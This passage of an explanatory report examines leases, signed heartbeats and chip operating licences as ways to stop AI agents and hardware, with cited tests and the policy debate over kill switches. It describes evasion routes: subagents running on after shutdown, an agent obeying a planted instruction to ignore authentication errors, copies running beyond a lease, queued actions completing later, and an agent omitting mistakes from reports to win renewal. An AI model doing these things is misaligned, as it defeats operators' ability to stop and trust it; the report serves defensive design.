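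Leases also stop subagents when the network splits. Suppose the issuer is in one data centre, and 20 subagents and their gates are in another. If the connection fails, the subagents keep working on their current leases for another 40 to 60 seconds, and then the gates refuse them. The operator can't see this happen but knows that after 91 seconds everything has stopped. A stop command sent during the outage would not arrive. A gate that had to ask a central server about each permission would get no answer, and would have to either refuse or accept every request.

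When the connection returns, the issuer should treat the next renewal as a restart. If a subagent was halfway through editing a set of files, a colleague may have changed them in the meantime, much as the excavator at Goonyella had moved by the time the truck began to reverse.

### Heartbeats for agent credentials

Ordinary software access credentials usually expire only after 15 to 60 minutes. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with 50 subagents that begins to introduce security flaws. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the subagents can keep installing faulty code until their credentials expire.

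In Deochake's proposed protocol, the parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and a subagent must include a recent one in each request. The gate needs only its own clock and a stored key to check the parent's signature, so it works without connecting to a central authority. It accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old. Because it counts their age in whole ten-second intervals, the limit must include one extra interval, plus one second for clock error, for a total of 41 seconds. In a test with accurate clocks, the last request got through after 39.2 seconds. The limit applies only to new requests, so a 30-second action that starts just before it could delay the complete stop to 71 seconds.

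Deochake also tested the protocol on five agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model from OpenAI. After the parent stopped, agents with ordinary credentials made 175 more calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another trial, an agent obeyed a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and kept trying, but the gate blocked all ten attempts. A more capable model might search harder for a way around the gate, so the result holds only if every tool the agent can reach is behind one.

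When the top agent in a four-level group of 49 stopped, the gates refused all the others within 16 seconds, under the limit of 20. But the published check examines only the heartbeat of an agent's direct parent, so a surviving agent in the middle of the hierarchy would also have to stop signing heartbeats for its own subagents before the gates refused them. An expiry time that agents can pass down but never extend would work even if that agent kept signing.

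Lost heartbeats cause needless refusals. In a simulation of 100 subagents over 100 intervals, with 10% of heartbeats lost, the gates wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Four independent losses in a row would explain refusals of only 0.01% of requests. Most of the rest probably came from subagents still waiting for their first heartbeat, so long-running agents should do better unless losses come in bursts. Sending heartbeats over two paths reduced the rate to 0.01%. Handing out heartbeats for three intervals in advance worked equally well, but those heartbeats remain usable after the parent stops and can delay the stop by another 30 seconds.

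The protocol's weak points are its clocks and keys. A gate whose clock is 30 seconds slow extends the 40-second window to 70 seconds. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can keep sending heartbeats without the parent, and the operator has to contact every gate to withdraw the key.

#### Related proposals and products

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends a broker that issues each agent a credential for a single task when the task begins. The credential limits both what the agent can do and how long it can do it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) supports such limits with a study of eight commercially used agents, which found that permission a user gave for one situation could remain usable after the situation changed. Matching permissions more closely to actions reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because time still passed between the user's consent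 and the action.

Expiry alone doesn't help if the situation changes while the lease is still valid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore proposes checking permission again when an action takes effect, so that a gate can reject the action if its basis has changed since the agent requested it. The evidence comes from an implementation in one domain.

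Other products act on command. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, has introduced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an organisation cut off access to AI models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a hardware design named Sentry that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Nvidia says Sentry can take milliseconds to isolate an agent that tries to leave its boundary. This is much faster than waiting for a lease to expire, but something has to detect the problem first.

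### Chips that stop without a new licence

Some researchers want to build expiring permission into the chip, so that it applies to any AI system the chip runs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes "operating licenses" for the specialised chips in data centres. A security module on each chip would block it from operating without a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

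*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version called offline licensing. A licence is a small signed file that specifies one chip and the number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work, for which it may run. Each licence has a serial number so that the chip accepts it only once. The chip counts down as it runs and halts at zero until it receives another valid licence. The owner can deliver the file by any means, so the chip needs no network connection.

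These licences last much longer than a lease for an agent. Petrie's sample licence covers 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second would use up in about six and a half days. Petrie suggests storing several licences on the chip so that it doesn't stop needlessly. With three spares, a chip could run for almost 26 days after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. A regulator could end a long training run by withholding licences, but this would be far too slow as an emergency stop.

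Counting cycles avoids clock error, but the licences then have no expiry date, so a chip that spends a year in a warehouse can still use the licences it has stored. A limit in calendar time requires a reliable clock on the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists such a clock among the requirements for a more ambitious design, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also describes. In this design, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. All data to and from the chip pass through this processor, which could enforce rules on the chip's behaviour.

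#### The case for chip licences

A chip licence would eventually make stolen or smuggled chips useless, even if nobody knew where they were. It would also help a government halt a dangerous project whose owner might not cooperate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a pause button that international bodies could use on hardware already in operation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of stopping, which would give a legitimate owner time to sort out a missed renewal.

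Much of the necessary technology already exists in commercial chips, but it isn't yet secure enough against a well-equipped owner who wants to defeat it. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make it secure enough. Petrie's design could reach chips already in use through a firmware update, but someone would have to persuade or force their owners to install it.

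#### The chip makers' objections

Reber, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on Nvidia's blog, argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers". Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, where a remote shutdown could be dangerous. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) reports that the Chinese government had accused Nvidia of hiding such functions in its H20 chips, which the company denied. Nvidia therefore also had a commercial reason to reject them publicly.

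The objection is strongest on the single point of failure. If one office issues licences for all chips, a breakdown or a hostile employee there could eventually stop all of them, and anyone who stole its signing key could keep forbidden chips running. Requiring signatures from any two of three independent issuers would reduce both risks, because the other two could still issue licences if one failed, and a thief would need two keys. The argument about CT scanners is weaker against CNAS's plan, which mainly covers data-centre chips. Reber's other complaint, that such switches work without the user's knowledge, doesn't fit a published scheme in which the owner loads the licences.

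The dispute is largely about who controls the stop. Reber accepts optional functions that the user controls, which may explain why Nvidia can oppose kill switches in chips while offering hardware that isolates agents.

The Chip Security Act, the bill at the centre of the American debate, would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms, mainly to verify their location, but it would not introduce expiring licences. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. CSIS, another Washington think tank, mentions periodic check-ins with a server as one possible mechanism in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, maintains in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that the text forbids kill switches. However, the clause it cites says that the bill may not be read as requiring certain mechanisms, which doesn't necessarily forbid them.

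In March 2026 the chip makers' trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In November senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill.

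### How far the comparison with machines holds

If somebody blocks renewals, the agent or chip stops, just as a machine stops when a jammer blocks its heartbeat. The drawback is also the same, because anyone who can block renewals can halt every service that depends on them.

This drawback can be worse for software, since one issuer may serve thousands of agents and an attacker doesn't need to be nearby. Suppose an issuer fails for five minutes while 1,000 agents hold 60-second leases that it renews every 20 seconds. The agents keep working for 50 seconds on average and then stand idle for 250, so together they lose about 69 hours of work. Frequent failures would also tempt people to lengthen the leases, just as needless stops tempt them to lengthen the timeouts on machines.

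#### Copies

A crane's receiver controls its only set of brakes, but an AI model is a file that can be copied, and a copy running on somebody else's computers needs no lease from the original operator. The lease therefore controls only access to the tools and data behind the gates. A chip licence would stop a copy too, but only if the copy runs on chips that need licences. An operator who relies on leases also has to protect the model's files and keep track of where it runs.

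#### Actions that outlive the program

An AI agent can leave work behind that other computers carry out after it stops, whereas a stopped crane doesn't finish its lift later. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that makes a reservation with an outside service and puts a message in a queue. The operator then cancels the task, withdraws the agent's credential and sees the program exit, but a remote worker program can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

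The longest action in the timing bound may therefore be a job that the agent scheduled for next week, in which case the 91 seconds limit only how long the agent can keep starting new actions. Zhu and Wang propose that each outside service install a barrier against anything that depends on the withdrawn permission. A coordinator then collects confirmations from all the services and accounts for messages still in transit. If any confirmation is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however much time has passed.

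In the tests, a late action still took effect in two runs where the operator had only cancelled the task, and in one run where the central authority had withdrawn permission but there was no barrier. The late action failed in all four runs with barriers. The tests used no real outside services, and the method can't cover a service that doesn't reliably report its state. An operator can avoid much of the problem by having the system recheck the lease when a queued or scheduled job runs.

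#### Influence over the renewal

Unlike a crane, an AI agent can influence the decision to keep it running. It often writes the reports that a person or monitoring program uses to decide whether to let it continue, and a report that leaves out a mistake may be enough to get its lease renewed. Deochake's protocol doesn't detect misbehaviour and assumes that something else will. The decision to renew should therefore be based on records from the gates, not on the agent's own account, and the agent should have no access to the issuer.

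People can also come to depend on an agent, and no technical measure prevents this. If a company has handed its customer service to AI agents, its managers have a strong reason to keep renewing the leases, even when they have doubts.

#### Services that people need

A heartbeat works for machines that are safe when they stop. Hospitals and power grids have to keep operating, so an AI system they depend on may not be safe to stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt, who observes that ending an agent can be costly or impractical where the stakes are high. Before giving such a system permission that expires, the operator needs a safe way for it to exit, such as a handover to staff or to a conventional control program.

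McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday operations and urges organisations to plan for one. This planning is even more important for a lease, because the shutdown can happen without anyone ordering it.

### Choosing between a lease and a stop command

A stop command is usually faster, and a lease works even when the command fails. An agent can have both, just as a heartbeat link has an active and a passive stop.

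| | Coding agent | Fleet of 1,000 agents | AI service behind critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Fast, but some actions may still take effect | Fails for any agent it doesn't reach | Gives staff time to prepare the handover |
| Lease | Stops the agent within the bound | Stops all agents within the bound | Can stop the service at a bad moment |
| Cost of a needless stop | One person waits | All the agents stand idle together | People may come to harm |
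| Reasonable choice | Both | Both, with the lease as the main safeguard | Stop command, with a lease only where a tested fallback exists |

#### A coding agent

A programmer who sees a coding agent delete the wrong files wants it to stop at once, not in 91 seconds. But Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that stop functions did not reliably prevent further actions in any of six widely used programs for running agents. Khan recommends a gate outside the agent that every action must pass. A stop command sent to this gate takes effect immediately, and if the command doesn't arrive, the agent stops when its lease expires. A needless stop does little harm here if the agent saves its work, so a lease of a minute or less is reasonable.

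#### A fleet of agents

A stop command has to reach every agent. If each delivery independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that 1,000 agents all stop is 37%. The operator can repeat the command, but has to know which agents exist, including subagents that other agents have started. A lease expires even if the operator doesn't know that the agent holding it exists.

The operator can also stop part of the fleet by renewing only the leases for the rest. The main weakness is the shared issuer, so the fleet should have a second one at another site. Both have to read the same stop button, or the second would keep renewing leases after the first had stopped.

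#### An AI service behind critical infrastructure

Suppose an AI service controls when large batteries charge and feed power into a grid. If its lease were short, an attacker could shut the service down when demand was highest by blocking the issuer. A 24-hour lease that the issuer renews every hour would give engineers at least 23 hours to repair a fault, but it would take too long to expire to stop a service that was damaging the grid. The operator therefore needs a stop command on a separate channel for urgent cases.

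A short lease is still possible if it covers only the AI service's permission to change the batteries' settings. When the lease expires, a conventional controller takes over and the batteries stay in use. The grid keeps its supply but loses some efficiency. A hospital that uses AI to sort scans by urgency could similarly fall back on radiologists to check the queue, if enough are on duty.

These fallbacks have to work at any moment, including during a storm or a night shift. For industrial robots, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. A grid operator can run the same test on the battery service, first in a simulation and then when demand is low, before letting a lapsed lease switch it off.
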